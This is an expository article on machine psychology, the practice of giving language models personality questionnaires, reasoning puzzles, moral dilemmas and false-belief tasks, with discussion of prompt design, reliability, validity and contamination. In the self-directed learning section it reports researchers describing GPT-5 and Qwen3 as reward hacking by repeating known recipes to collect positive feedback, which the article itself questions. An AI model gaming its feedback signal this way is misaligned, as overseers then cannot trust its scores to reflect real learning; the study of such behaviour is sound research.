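# Machine psychology: giving psychological tests to language models, and what the results can and cannot show

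## How a language model is made the subject of a psychological test

Machine psychology is the study of language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, using tests and experiments that psychologists developed for people. A researcher gives a model a test, such as a personality questionnaire, a logic puzzle, or a story in which one character holds a false belief, and draws a conclusion about the model from its answers. Hagendorff (2023), in *Machine Psychology*, proposed the name and gave the field a behaviourist approach, in which researchers study how outputs vary with inputs without examining the inside of the network.

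The term "machine psychology" overlaps with other labels. *AI Psychometrics* (Pellert, Lechner and colleagues, 2024) uses its title term for work with questionnaires, *Large language model psychometrics* (Ye, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reviews much of the same research, and *The Personality Illusion* (2025) treats "machine psychology" and "AI psychology" as one field. The choice of label matters less than distinguishing the field from benchmarking and from the use of models as substitutes for people, since both often involve the same models and even the same test items.

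A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with an agreed way of marking them. Developers use the score to rank models and to improve the next model. A psychologist has no stake in a higher score. If a model gets a puzzle wrong, the psychologist wants to know which wrong answer it gave, whether people tend to give the same one, and what change to the puzzle makes the error go away.

Researchers who put models in the place of human participants want to learn about people, which is why Hagendorff called such work "reverse machine psychology". Whether this method works is disputed. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) made small changes of wording that greatly changed what a sentence meant, and found that human and model answers diverged. This happened even with CENTAUR, a model that its developers had trained further on people's answers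 in psychological studies. The finding is evidence against replacing human participants with models, but researchers in machine psychology can still describe how a model reacts to wording when people react differently.

The same output can be used to support different claims, and the claim determines how much evidence is enough. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2025) gives the example of a model that outputs "I am anxious". A researcher who only describes what the model does under stated conditions must still show that the test measures what its name suggests. Claiming that the model simulates anxious people also requires human data, and the model's responses must still match those data when the test format changes. To claim that the model helps explain how human anxiety works, a researcher must also show that the processes inside the model are informative about the human ones.

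### From machine behaviour to machine psychology

The idea of giving machines human tests is much older than language models. Pellert and colleagues trace it to the first decades of AI, when Thomas Evans wrote a program that solved geometric analogy problems from a 1940s intelligence test, and Allen Newell suggested building one program that could take a whole standard intelligence test. These tests gave engineers a goal, and doing well on one was a reason to call a program intelligent.

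In *Machine behaviour*, a 2019 review in *Nature*, Rahwan, Cebrian and colleagues proposed observing intelligent machines much as ethologists observe animals, as "a class of actors with particular behavioural patterns and ecology". They took four questions to ask of any behaviour from the ethologist Nikolaas Tinbergen: what mechanism produces it, how it develops, what function it has, and how it evolved. They complained that the people studying machines were mostly the engineers who had built them, and that engineers rarely have training in experimental method. Their examples were news-ranking algorithms, credit scoring, trading software and driverless cars, which cannot answer questionnaires.

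Hagendorff moved from ethology to psychology because language models can handle language, so the language-based methods of human psychology can add to or replace the simpler methods that suit animals and robots. By 2023, scattered studies had given GPT-3 and its contemporaries decision-making problems, personality inventories and intelligence tests. Nearly all of these studies dated from 2022 onward, and they had no shared name or rules. Hagendorff named the field machine psychology, surveyed ten branches of psychology that could contribute to it, and gave advice on writing prompts. The idea spread, and in August 2024 IRIS3D's *New Publication* (2024), an announcement from Hagendorff's research group at the University of Stuttgart, presented a rewritten version of the paper with co-authors from Google DeepMind, the Helmholtz Institute for Human-Centered AI and TU Munich.

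### The case for testing behaviour

The first argument for machine psychology is that users encounter a model's behaviour, not the numbers inside the network. If a chatbot's advice flatters the user or leans one way politically, researchers can study that in its outputs.

Researchers can run a behavioural experiment on a model without seeing its code or training data. Rahwan and colleagues pointed out that companies keep both secret for the most widely used systems, so outsiders can often observe only inputs and outputs. They added that even someone who has the code may be unable to predict what the system will do. But researchers who test a closed model may not know exactly what they tested, because a company can filter the model's answers or change the version without telling anyone. Pellert and colleagues left GPT-3 and GPT-4 out of their demonstrations partly for this reason.

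An accuracy score can also hide how a model arrived at its answers. Lin describes a case from Strachan and colleagues, who in 2024 gave several models a series of tests about other people's mental states. Llama-2 70B did poorly on most of them, but beat both humans and GPT-4 at recognising a faux pas, where someone says something hurtful without knowing it. When the researchers added stories in which the speaker probably did know, the model still answered that the speaker didn't. It had been giving a fixed answer, which happened to be correct on the original test.

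Hagendorff separates asking a model about itself from observing what it does. To test whether a model avoids risk, a researcher could ask it to rate the statement "I enjoy taking risks" from 1 to 5, or could offer it pairs of gambles, change only the odds between versions, and record its choices. The rating is a self-report, so it is evidence about the model's choices only if the model describes itself accurately. The gambles avoid that assumption, but the versions must not differ in anything besides the odds that affects the answer, which is hard to arrange. Hagendorff thought that both methods carry over to language models, but doubted that open-ended interviews would be reliable enough.

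Much of the disagreement over individual studies is about whether words like "personality" can legitimately be applied to language models. Hagendorff defends using them because we use such words for people without being able to match them to particular patterns of brain activity, and they still help explain what people do. Lin would use the word only after there is evidence that the score behaves as a measure of personality should.

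### What kind of test taker a language model is

A language model takes text and computes how likely each possible token (a word or piece of a word) is to come next. Software picks one, adds it to the text, and runs the model again. The model learns to make these predictions from an enormous body of text in the first stage of training, called pretraining. According to documentation from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, a pretrained model is not very good at answering questions or following instructions. Developers therefore train it further on examples and on human judgements of its answers, until it responds like a helpful assistant.

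Both stages of training can affect a test score. The text used in the first stage contains many people's descriptions of themselves, and quite possibly the test as well (a later section covers this problem, called contamination). The later training rewards answers that raters like. According to Lin, this can teach a model to agree with statements and to present itself well, whatever the item is about.

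The text a tester sends to the model is called the prompt. A system prompt is a standing instruction placed before the conversation, such as a role to play. While answering, the model can refer back only to what fits in its context window. Anthropic's *Glossary* compares this window to working memory and distinguishes it from the data the model learned from.

The temperature setting controls how random the choice of token is. The software picks a token with probability proportional to exp(z/T), where z is the score the model gives that token and T is the temperature. A model that answers "agree" 60% of the time and "disagree" 40% at temperature 1 will answer "agree" about 69% of the time at 0.5, and always or nearly always at 0 (Anthropic warns that even at 0 the results are not fully deterministic). A researcher who tests only at 0 would therefore see firm opinions in a model that sampling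 at 1 would show to be close to undecided.

Older studies often recommend setting the temperature to 0 so that results can be repeated exactly. This is impossible on some current models, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which ignores the setting according to OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide*. Newer models also reason at some length before they answer, and Anthropic's *What's new in Claude Opus 5.5* states that users of that model cannot turn this off. The default effort went from high on Claude Opus 5 to medium on Opus 5.5, so a researcher who compares the two at their default settings changes the test conditions along with the model.

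Finally, a model does not remember earlier sittings unless the tester includes them in the new conversation. Anthropic's *Using the Messages API* describes the interface through which programs reach Claude as stateless, so the tester has to send the whole conversation again with each new message. A feature in beta can hold a conversation on the server, but only for a few minutes after its last use. Psychologists do not have this advantage with people, who get tired, get bored and remember what they said last time. The tester can also write the model's earlier replies, so that the conversation contains answers the model never gave.

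### One administration, step by step

In *MacBehaviour*, Duan, Li and Cai (2024) present a software package for running such experiments and try it out on a finding from 1999. Cassidy and colleagues had shown that English speakers guess the gender of an invented name from its sound. People asked to finish a sentence that begins "After Corla went to bed" tend to continue with "she", but they tend to write "he" when the name is "Corlak". Duan and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5, Llama-2 7B and Vicuna 13B would do the same. Newer models have since replaced all three, but the procedure has changed little.

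The test items in one study were 16 sets of sentence fragments, each containing an invented name. The choice of items limits what a score can mean. A study that uses one moral dilemma to represent all of moral reasoning measures very little of it, however many times it repeats the dilemma. Hagendorff advises writing new items instead of reusing published ones, and testing many slightly different versions of each.

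The researcher then writes the prompt. Duan and colleagues told the model in the system prompt that it was a participant in a psycholinguistic experiment, then asked it to repeat each fragment and complete the sentence. Small details of the prompt can greatly affect the results. Lin describes a 2025 study in which Oh and Demberg changed the labels on a moral dilemma from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", and many of the models' preferences reversed. If the prompt doesn't explain the task, a model being tested for its taste for risk may calculate expected values instead of showing its own preference. But a prompt that explains too much turns the experiment into a test of following instructions.

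The tester also has to choose the form of the answer. Duan and colleagues let the models write a sentence of up to 80 tokens. In another version, they measured the probabilities that the model gave to "she" or "her" and to "he" or "his" as the next word. Questionnaires usually use ratings, and the layout of the options can change the result. Gupta and colleagues, cited by Lin, found that personality profiles changed when the options had letters instead of numbers, or when the scale was reversed. Pellert and colleagues avoided written answers by having models estimate the probability that each verbal option, from "disagree strongly" to "agree strongly", followed from the item.

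The tester then collects answers, usually many per item, and must decide whether to put all the items in one conversation or start a new one for each. In a single conversation, the model's earlier answers become part of the text it uses to predict later ones. Duan and colleagues ran both designs, measuring the share of feminine pronouns in the model's answers for names like Corla and for names like Corlak.

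| Model | All items in one conversation | A new conversation for each item |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 64% and 34% | 68% and 8% |
| Llama-2 7B | 38% and 11% | 63% and 12% |
| Vicuna 13B | 42% and 21% | 36% and 7% |

Every model shows the human tendency in both designs, but its size can differ widely between them. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the two kinds of name is 30 percentage points in one design and 60 in the other. The researchers also gave the instructions differently in the two designs, so the influence of earlier answers may not explain all of the difference.

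A thousand answers from one model are not a thousand participants, since they all come from the same network with the same training. Lin warns that treating them as separate people makes a result look far more certain than it is. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) counts each model as one individual, which would give the table above three participants. Its researchers describe this way of counting as the usual practice.

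The way researchers extract answers from a model's replies can affect the results. Duan and colleagues had an especially simple case and used a script that searched each sentence for a pronoun. Questionnaires are harder because a model may decline to answer, or explain that it has no feelings and then give a rating anyway. The average score will differ depending on whether researchers drop such replies, ask again, or enter them as the middle of the scale. Hagendorff recommends automatic extraction only where the answers are short and regular, and human raters for the rest.

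An inventory is a published questionnaire with fixed items and rules. To score one, researchers average the ratings for each trait after flipping those on reverse-keyed items, where agreement counts against the trait. Suppose a model answers two extraversion items, "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", and rates its agreement with each as 4 out of 5. The second rating flips to 2, so the average is 3, the midpoint of the scale. The model is scored as moderately extraverted, and the average conceals that it agreed with two contradictory statements.

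Last, the tester chooses a group of people and compares the model's score with their norms. Pellert and colleagues compared several early models' scores on a moral questionnaire with those of politically moderate Americans. The models put more weight on authority, group loyalty and purity, which usually goes with conservative views. The same scores would presumably have looked less remarkable in comparison with a conservative sample. Duan and colleagues plotted the 1999 human results next to their own for reference only, because they had altered some of the items.

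### What a score needs before it means anything

Psychologists check whether a test gives consistent results, measures what it is meant to measure, and predicts how people later behave.

Steadiness is called reliability. Lin's example is a thermometer that gives a healthy person a normal temperature, then a high fever, then a reading well below normal: whatever its other merits, it cannot detect a fever. A tester can check reliability by giving the test again, by rewording it, or by seeing whether items about the same trait agree with each other. The check comes first for a mathematical reason. Random error in a test weakens its correlation with everything else:

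observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the test × reliability of the other measure)

If a personality test has a reliability of 0.40, its scores cannot correlate above √0.40, or about 0.63, with an outcome, even if that outcome is measured perfectly and depends only on the trait. Good personality tests for humans are much more reliable. The Big Five Inventory-2, a standard questionnaire, has a reliability of 0.76 to 0.84 when people take it twice, eight weeks apart.

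The property a test is meant to measure is called the construct, and construct validity is the evidence that the test does measure it. If a child who arrived in the country last month takes an arithmetic exam made up of word problems each week, the marks may be steady and still reflect the child's English. Similarly, a model tested at temperature 0 will give almost the same answers each time, but this consistency is not evidence that the test measures the intended construct.

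Criterion validity is agreement between the score and relevant behaviour outside the test. A driving test has criterion validity if people who pass have fewer accidents than those who fail would have if they were allowed to drive. A model that scores high on conscientiousness should likewise work carefully on long tasks, and a researcher can check whether it does.

Validation evidence supports a reading of a questionnaire's scores only for the kind of people who took part in the validation. An item about feeling exhausted may be a fair sign of depression in most adults, but the parents of a newborn will agree with it for another reason, so a clinic that used the ordinary cut-off would overestimate depression among them. The test lacks what psychologists call measurement invariance across these groups. It has to relate to its construct in the same way in both before their scores can be compared.

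Language models differ far more than new parents do from the people a test was designed for. When a person agrees that "I worry about the future", the answer draws on a life that continues after the test and a body that threats can harm. Lin notes that nobody has established anything comparable in current models, so the same answer may reflect something else, or only a habit of phrasing. Evidence that a test works on models has to come from models, and they do not form a single population. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* reports that Coda-Forno and colleagues checked an anxiety questionnaire on 12 models in 2023 by rewording it and shuffling the answer options, and that its reliability was acceptable for six. A new version of any of those six would need to be checked again.

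## Cognitive experiments on reasoning, judgement and decision-making

Cognitive psychologists usually study reasoning by setting problems for which different ways of thinking lead to different answers. They use a person's answer to infer how that person reasoned, and seldom ask directly.

A well-known example is the bat-and-ball problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a short set of questions that look easier than they are. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. How much does the ball cost? Many people say 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5. Since the original and its answer appear all over the internet, researchers change the objects and the numbers. Suppose that a kettle and a cup cost $46 together, and that the kettle costs $40 more than the cup. The intuitive answer is $6, which comes from subtracting 40 from 46. But if the cup costs $6,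 the kettle costs $46 and the total is $52. If c is the price of the cup, then

c + (c + 40) = 46, so 2c = 6 and c = 3.

A wrong answer can indicate which mistake the model made. An answer of $6 suggests that it took $40 as the price of the kettle, $23 suggests that it split the total evenly, and 5 cents suggests that it repeated the answer to the original problem.

The correct answer is harder to interpret, because a model could reach $3 by algebra or by a memorised rule for questions of this kind (subtract, then halve). In the 2024 version of *Machine Psychology*, Hagendorff and several co-authors warn that a behaviour is evidence of an ability only if a good control condition (a matched version of the task) rules out other explanations. Failure is ambiguous too, because a tired person can get an easy sum wrong and still be able to do arithmetic. Psychologists therefore distinguish competence,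 what someone is able to do, from performance on a particular occasion.

### Human-like mistakes that came and went

*Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3* (Binz and Schulz, 2022) was among the first papers to report such experiments on a language model. Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 twelve short problems, many of them from famous studies. It solved six and made common human mistakes on the other six. For example, it said that Linda, an outspoken and politically active woman, was more likely to be a "bank teller and active feminist" than a "bank teller", which is impossible because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

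Small changes to the problems led to much stranger errors. When Binz and Schulz altered the bat-and-ball problem so that the bat cost $1.00 more than the bat, GPT-3 still answered 10 cents. They also changed a problem in which 85% of a city's taxis are green and 15% are blue, asking how likely it was that the taxi in an accident was black. GPT-3 answered 20%.

The researchers also gave GPT-3 the Wason selection task, in which four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and the rule is that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. To test the rule, you need to turn over A and 7, because an odd number behind the A or a vowel behind the 7 would break it. Most people choose A and 4. GPT-3 chose correctly, but when the researchers listed the same cards in a different order, it chose A and K. Its twelve human-like answers are therefore weak evidence about how it reasoned, especially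 as many of the problems were probably in its training data.

Binz and Schulz then used problems that a program can generate in large numbers. On more than 13,000 choices between gambles, the largest GPT-3 model did better than chance but worse than people, and three smaller versions did no better than chance. The large model also showed three of the six biases that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky had found in human choices. One was a preference for a guaranteed payout over a risky one worth slightly more on average. If GPT-3 had simply picked up human biases from its training text, it should have shown all six.

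In *Human-like intuitive behavior and reasoning biases emerged in large language models*, Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski (2023) made 150 new questions modelled on the Cognitive Reflection Test to avoid familiar items. They gave the questions to ten OpenAI models, from GPT-1 to ChatGPT-4, and to 455 people.

| Test taker | Intuitive but wrong | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| People | 55% | 38% |
| GPT-3-davinci-003 | 80% | 5% |
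| ChatGPT-3.5 | 15% | 59% |
| ChatGPT-4 | 0% | 96% |

The smallest models are missing from this table because they rarely understood the questions well enough to make the human-like mistake. GPT-1 answered one question with "a lot". Two of the smaller GPT-3 models got 15% right, nearly all on one type of question, where repeating the number that occurs most often in the question gives the correct answer. The human-like mistake appeared only in models that could follow the questions, and it disappeared in ChatGPT.

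The same thing happened with 50 questions that contain a false assumption, such as how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark (it was Noah). GPT-3-davinci-003 missed the false assumption 72% of the time, while ChatGPT-4 identified it 88% of the time. Whenever a model missed a false assumption, Hagendorff and colleagues asked it separately for the relevant fact and counted the original answer as intuitive only if the model gave it correctly, which makes the results more convincing.

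The pattern may not extend far beyond OpenAI's models and these two kinds of task. In *(Ir)rationality and cognitive biases in large language models*, a 2024 study of a wider range of models, most wrong answers were not the mistakes that people make. GPT-3.5 made the human mistake most often, but in only 21.7% of cases.

### Believable conclusions

People also reason less well when logic conflicts with what they know. For example, many people accept the argument "All dogs are animals; some animals are pets; therefore some dogs are pets" because its conclusion is true, even though the argument is invalid, since the pets in question might all be cats. If you replace "pets" with "cats", the form stays the same but hardly anyone accepts the argument. Psychologists call this influence of subject matter on logical judgement a content effect.

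In *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (2022), Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues gave new problems they had written to people and to several models, including GPT-3.5 and versions of Google's PaLM 2. Like people, the models judged arguments more accurately when the logical answer was also the believable one. Both people and models were nearly always right on very easy inferences about which of two things is bigger, whatever the content. The models were also more confident on the problems that people answered faster.

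Models resembled people less closely in the details. On the Wason task, people tended to choose the cards that the rule mentions, whereas models made this mistake less often and more often chose a card to which the rule didn't apply. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the content effect may arise because models copied faulty inferences from human writing, or because they learned what is usually true, which helps them predict text. Both explanations fit the models' answers, so the researchers propose changing the training data to test which is right.

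More recent models still show the effect when they answer without reasoning first. Bertolazzi, Pezzelle and Bernardi (2025), in *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility*, tested ten models of up to 32 billion parameters. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, it recognised 100% of valid arguments with a true conclusion but only 61% of those with a false one. It recognised 98% of invalid arguments when the conclusion was false and 67.5% when it was true. The two gaps average 0.348 on a scale from 0 (believability has no influence) to 1 (it decides every answer). When the model reasoned step by step first, the figure fell to 0.096. For Qwen3-14B, a newer model that its developers trained to reason at length, it fell from 0.213 to 0.014.

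This is good evidence that written reasoning reduces the bias. Bertolazzi and colleagues gave the same model the same problems with and without written reasoning, so neither familiarity with the problems nor a difference in training can explain the change.

### Similar scores, different strategies

A correct answer or a high score can come from a strategy that people don't use. *CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024) tested 35 models on seven experiments on learning and decision-making, recording their scores and ten measures of how they approached the tasks. One task offers two slot machines with unknown payouts. People often try the machine they know less about, particularly when they have many turns left to use what they learn. Most of the seven best-known models, including GPT-4, scored above the human average on this task, but mainly by staying with the machine that had paid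 more so far.

In another task, a player earns money with each pump of a balloon but loses it all if the balloon bursts before they cash in. A player who never pumps and one who pumps until the balloon bursts both end up with nothing. Two versions of LLaMA-2-70B, one with chat training and one without, got the same score on this task but had opposite attitudes to risk. Across the ten measures, models trained on human ratings were on average 11.7% closer to people than those that weren't, but none of the seven best-known models resembled people on most of the measures.

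These tasks set a goal for the player, but in *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026), players choose their own. The study uses an alchemy game with six potions, each with a hidden recipe of two or four ingredients. On each of 144 turns, the player picks a potion, guesses its recipe and finds out whether it worked. Players don't have to learn all six recipes, and they aren't told in advance about the test at the end. The researchers compared 175 people with 50 runs each of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Qwen3 32B and Centaur, the model trained on people's answers in psychological studies.

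People spread their choices over nearly all the potions, got 40% of their guesses right while learning, and scored 64% on the surprise test for the same potions. GPT-5 and Qwen3 did better than people while learning, but their scores dropped sharply on the test because they had kept making potions they already knew. Molinaro and colleagues call this reward hacking, meaning that the models exploited a known way to get positive feedback. But no potion counted for more than another, and repeating a known recipe makes sense for a player who wants as many successes as possible. The result shows that people and models behave differently when nobody tells them what to aim for, which isn't necessarily a defect.

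Claude Sonnet 4.5 did poorly throughout, though it improved when the researchers replaced potions with acrobatic moves. Gemini 2.5 Pro came closest to people in its choice of goals and scored almost perfectly on the test, but its runs differed from one another much less than people did. The results changed little when the researchers asked models to act as human participants or replaced the words in the game with invented ones. Step-by-step reasoning improved performance and made Gemini rotate through the potions more, while GPT-5's choice of goals stayed largely the same. This check was important because the researchers had run GPT-5 with minimal reasoning in the main experiment.

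### Scoring above the human average

Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, gave five tests of how well people understand and manage emotions to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. One question asks what Alfonso most likely feels when an unpleasant supervisor leaves his workplace, and the answer is presumably relief. Each model took each test ten times. The models averaged 81%, while the human average in the tests' original validation studies was 56%.

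On these tests, the models picked the officially correct option more often than the people in the samples, who were mostly Australian undergraduates, students and staff at a university, and online workers. That is relevant to a chatbot that gives advice about feelings. But the correct options come from expert opinion and psychological theories of emotion, which the models' training data presumably covers at length, and the full questions of three of the five tests are available online.

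Schlegel and colleagues cautiously describe the models' answers as consistent with accurate knowledge about emotions. The scores don't establish that the models have more emotional intelligence than people, because nobody has shown that they mean the same thing for both. One question asks what you would do if a colleague were in tears ten minutes before your meeting. A person's answer may be some evidence of how that person treats colleagues, but a model has no colleagues, and its answer shows only that it can identify the recommended response. To find out how a model treats upset users, researchers would have to observe it in conversations without a list of options to choose from.

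The second half of the study gives some evidence against pure memorisation. ChatGPT-4 wrote new versions of all five tests, and 467 people took both the old and the new versions. The two versions were equally difficult, and people who did well on one tended to do well on the other (a correlation of 0.46). However, the model was given the original questions and their correct answers when it wrote the new ones.

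### Moral decisions

Some human biases are stronger in models than in people. One is omission bias, the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *Large language models amplify human biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas and found a stronger omission bias in the models. The models also tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives the example of a roommate who has a serious problem while you are on an important call. It is contradictory to answer "no" both when asked whether you should leave the call to help and when asked whether you should stay on the call instead of helping. As the headline suggests, the bias may come from the later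 training that turns a model into an assistant. If so, training can add biases as well as remove them.

Bigger models seem to have less of a bias towards inaction. Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, point out that Cheung and colleagues had only 13 paired dilemmas, and they built 218 pairs of their own. In one pair, a friend could put a badly injured deer out of its misery. In the first version, the question is whether you will tell the friend to do it. In the second, the friend is about to do it anyway, and the question is whether you will stop them. A model that consistently favours a quick death for the deer should answer "yes" and then "no". A model that answers "no" to both chooses not to intervene each time, although the deer suffers in one case and dies in the other.

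| Model family | Smaller version: "no" to both | Larger version: "no" to both |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12B, 27B) | 55% | 30% |
| Llama 3.1 (8B, 70B) | 49% | 11% |
| Qwen3.5 (9B, 27B) | 27% | 17% |

These rates are high partly because Lee and colleagues kept only dilemmas on which simulated followers of different moral philosophies disagreed. The average across models was 30% on these dilemmas and 17% on a random sample of the full set. The design also confounds omission bias with a habit of saying "no", because "no" is always the inactive answer. Adding a version that asks "Will you let your friend go ahead?", where "yes" means doing nothing, would separate the two.

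A low omission bias isn't always an improvement. Gemini 2.0 Flash answered "no" to both questions in only 6% of pairs, but it answered "yes" to both in 23%, which is just as inconsistent. Dentella, Marelli and Rinaldi (2026) argue more broadly, in *LLMs displaying less cognitive bias are not necessarily better decision makers*, that many biases are shortcuts that work well in ordinary circumstances, and that correcting one means deciding what the right choice would have been. If a self-driving car has to hit either three pedestrians or one, there is no neutral option for an unbiased system to take. Their argument is weaker against a model that contradicts itself about the deer, since its advice will be wrong in one of the two cases whichever outcome is better.

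Reasoning models can also give different moral advice. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports 1,000 answers each from GPT-4o and the reasoning model o1-mini to two dilemmas. When a user asked whether to pull a lever to divert a runaway trolley, o1-mini answered "yes" 99.2% of the time and GPT-4o 41.5%. When the question was whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, o1-mini answered "yes" 40.1% of the time and GPT-4o never did. The two models differ in more than reasoning, so the cause is uncertain. Oh and Demberg (2025) give a further reason for caution in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, where they conclude from the experiment with relabelled options that earlier claims about models' moral judgements do not stand.

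### Repeating hundreds of experiments

Findings from single experiments conflict, and it's easy to pick the ones that make models look human or alien. *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 50 models on 258 experiments from 100 published papers, covering topics such as blame, cause and effect, and how objects move. Many of the questions have no correct answer. The researchers measured how closely each model's average answers followed people's, using R², the square of the correlation between the two. The best score on experiments with text was 0.59. The same comparison between two groups of the human participants, corrected for the smaller samples, gave 0.93.

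Wu and colleagues checked whether old or noisy human data could explain the gap between models and people by repeating 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants. The new answers matched the original ones with an average R² of 0.84, against 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They also considered whether models differ from people because they are better at the tasks. In the only 11 experiments that reported accuracy, people got 79% right and Gemini 73%, a difference that could be due to chance. Gemini's answers were also more like people's where its accuracy was higher relative to theirs, the opposite of what one would expect if greater ability caused the gap.

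Larger models matched people more closely. On text, newer models with public weights did no better than older ones of the same size. Progress was also much slower than on mathematics and coding tests, perhaps because developers can train a model on problems with checkable answers but have no such signal for how much blame people assign. The match varied widely even between experiments from the same paper, so a good result on one causal reasoning task is weak evidence of a good result on another.

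### Why a bias disappears

Some classic biases have become weaker in language models. *Cross-linguistic patterns of cognitive biases in large language models* (2026) describes tests of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in English, Hebrew and Russian. On the Wason task, the models did better than people in every condition except ChatGPT in Russian. But when asked how common certain words are, they still showed the availability heuristic, which is the tendency to judge things as more common when examples come to mind easily. In *The Bias is in the Details* (2025), 45 models gave answers consistent with a bias in 17.8% to 57.3% of cases. The rate was lower for larger models and with more detailed prompts.

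When a bias disappears, the model may be reasoning better, it may have seen the test items and their answers, or its developers may have trained it on enough similar problems to remove this particular error. Variations on the kettle problem could help to distinguish these explanations. One would keep the wording close to the original but remove the trap: a kettle and a cup cost $46 together, and the kettle costs $40. The correct answer is now $6, but a model that has only learned to subtract and halve will answer $3.

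| Explanation | New numbers, same trap | Trap removed | Unfamiliar kind of trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model has memorised the items | Wrong | Possibly a published answer | Wrong |
| Developers trained against this error | Correct | $3, which is wrong | Wrong |
| Model reasons better | Correct | $6, which is correct | Correct |

The boundaries are less sharp in practice, since training on enough kinds of trap may produce a general skill. Test items are no longer very hard to write. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2025) generated 30,000 tests for 30 biases in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*. It is harder to be sure that a trap is new to a model when developers do not publish their training data.

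Hagendorff and colleagues ran part of this comparison in 2023. They first told ChatGPT-4 to answer as briefly as possible, without explanation. Its accuracy fell only from 95% to 88%, so its success did not depend entirely on written reasoning. Then they showed GPT-3-davinci-003 some solved examples before each question. On questions about machines making widgets, two examples raised its accuracy from 2% to 92%. On bat-and-ball problems, 30 examples raised it from 0% to 78%. Examples of similar problems can therefore remove much of the error, and the researchers thought ChatGPT's training had probably included such problems. They found this less plausible for the questions with false assumptions, which vary much more. OpenAI had not disclosed enough about the training to settle the question.

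A fuller comparison would give all these items to the same model before and after its later training, both with and without written reasoning. If the bias is already gone before the later training, that training can't be the cause. If the bias returns when the model has to answer immediately, written reasoning was suppressing it. Outside researchers can't run this comparison on a model such as Claude Opus 5.5, because users can't turn its reasoning off or access the earlier version. They need models whose developers release both versions.

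## Experiments that alter the test items: theory of mind and analogy

The kettle problem without its trap is an altered item. The researcher takes a question that a model answers correctly, changes a detail, and checks whether the model's answer changes if and only if the correct answer does. A model that repeats its old answer when a different one is now correct was probably responding to the familiar wording. The best-known dispute about such experiments concerns theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know, believe and want.

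### The false-belief task

Psychologists often test theory of mind in children with a false-belief task, which Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner introduced in 1983. In one version, Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves the room, and Anne moves the marble to a box. The child has to say where Sally will look for it. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally doesn't know that Anne moved the marble. Children develop this understanding between the ages of about four and six, according to Keller and Eisenmann (2026), in *Understanding Large Language Models*.

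The test works only because Sally's belief is false. If Anne had left the marble alone, a child could answer "the basket" just by saying where the marble is. After Anne moves it, the child knows it is in the box, so a child who says "the basket" has probably separated what Sally believes from what they know themselves. This inference relies on our knowing that children have not read the decades of papers about Sally and Anne, which a language model may well have been trained on.

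Another version uses a misleading label. A bag is full of popcorn, but the label says "chocolate". Sam, who has never seen the bag before and can't see inside, reads the label. The test asks what she believes is in the bag, and the correct answer is chocolate, since the label is all she has to go on. A small change in wording makes the bag transparent. Sam still reads the "chocolate" label, but she can now see the popcorn, so the correct answer is popcorn.

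Different ways of answering lead to different patterns across versions of the story:

| Way of answering | Opaque bag | Transparent bag | Opaque bag with a correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out what Sam knows | Chocolate | Popcorn | Popcorn |
| Copy the label | Chocolate | Chocolate | Popcorn |
| Assume that Sam is mistaken | Chocolate | Chocolate | Anything but popcorn |
| Name the contents | Popcorn | Popcorn | Popcorn |

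In the original story, a model that names the bag's contents answers incorrectly, but a model that copies the label answers correctly without considering Sam at all. Copying the label fails when the bag is transparent, because Sam can see what is inside.

### Kosinski's tasks and Ullman's alterations

In *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks*, Kosinski (2023) gave models stories with misleading labels and stories in which an object is moved. The classic stories were probably in the models' training data, so a research assistant who didn't know the hypothesis wrote new ones. In the first version of the study, from February 2023, GPT-3-davinci-003 solved 90% of the tasks. Kosinski suggested that theory of mind may have emerged as a by-product of learning to predict text, which is full of characters with differing beliefs.

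In *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, published the same month, Ullman (2023) altered two of the stories in four ways each. When the bag was transparent, the same model still gave a 95% probability to "chocolate" as the completion of "She believes that the bag is full of". The probability was 98% when Sam couldn't read, 97% when a friend had told her about the popcorn and she believed the friend, and 87% when she had filled the bag and written the label herself. In the other story, John puts a cat in a basket and Mark moves it to a box while John is out. The model gave a 99% probability that Mark thinks the cat is in the basket, although he had moved it.

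The model's answers about the transparent bag were inconsistent. When the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, popcorn became the more likely answer, at 58%. Ullman initially reported that the model got this version wrong too, but later traced the error to an accidental extra space in the prompt.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets a hundred easy multiplications right but can't work out 213 × 261, it has probably memorised the easy ones. Kosinski replied that eight examples built from two stories don't establish how often a model fails. He is right, but Ullman's main claim was about how the model reached its answers. The model gave the original story's answer to all eight altered versions, which is evidence of a shortcut even in a small sample.

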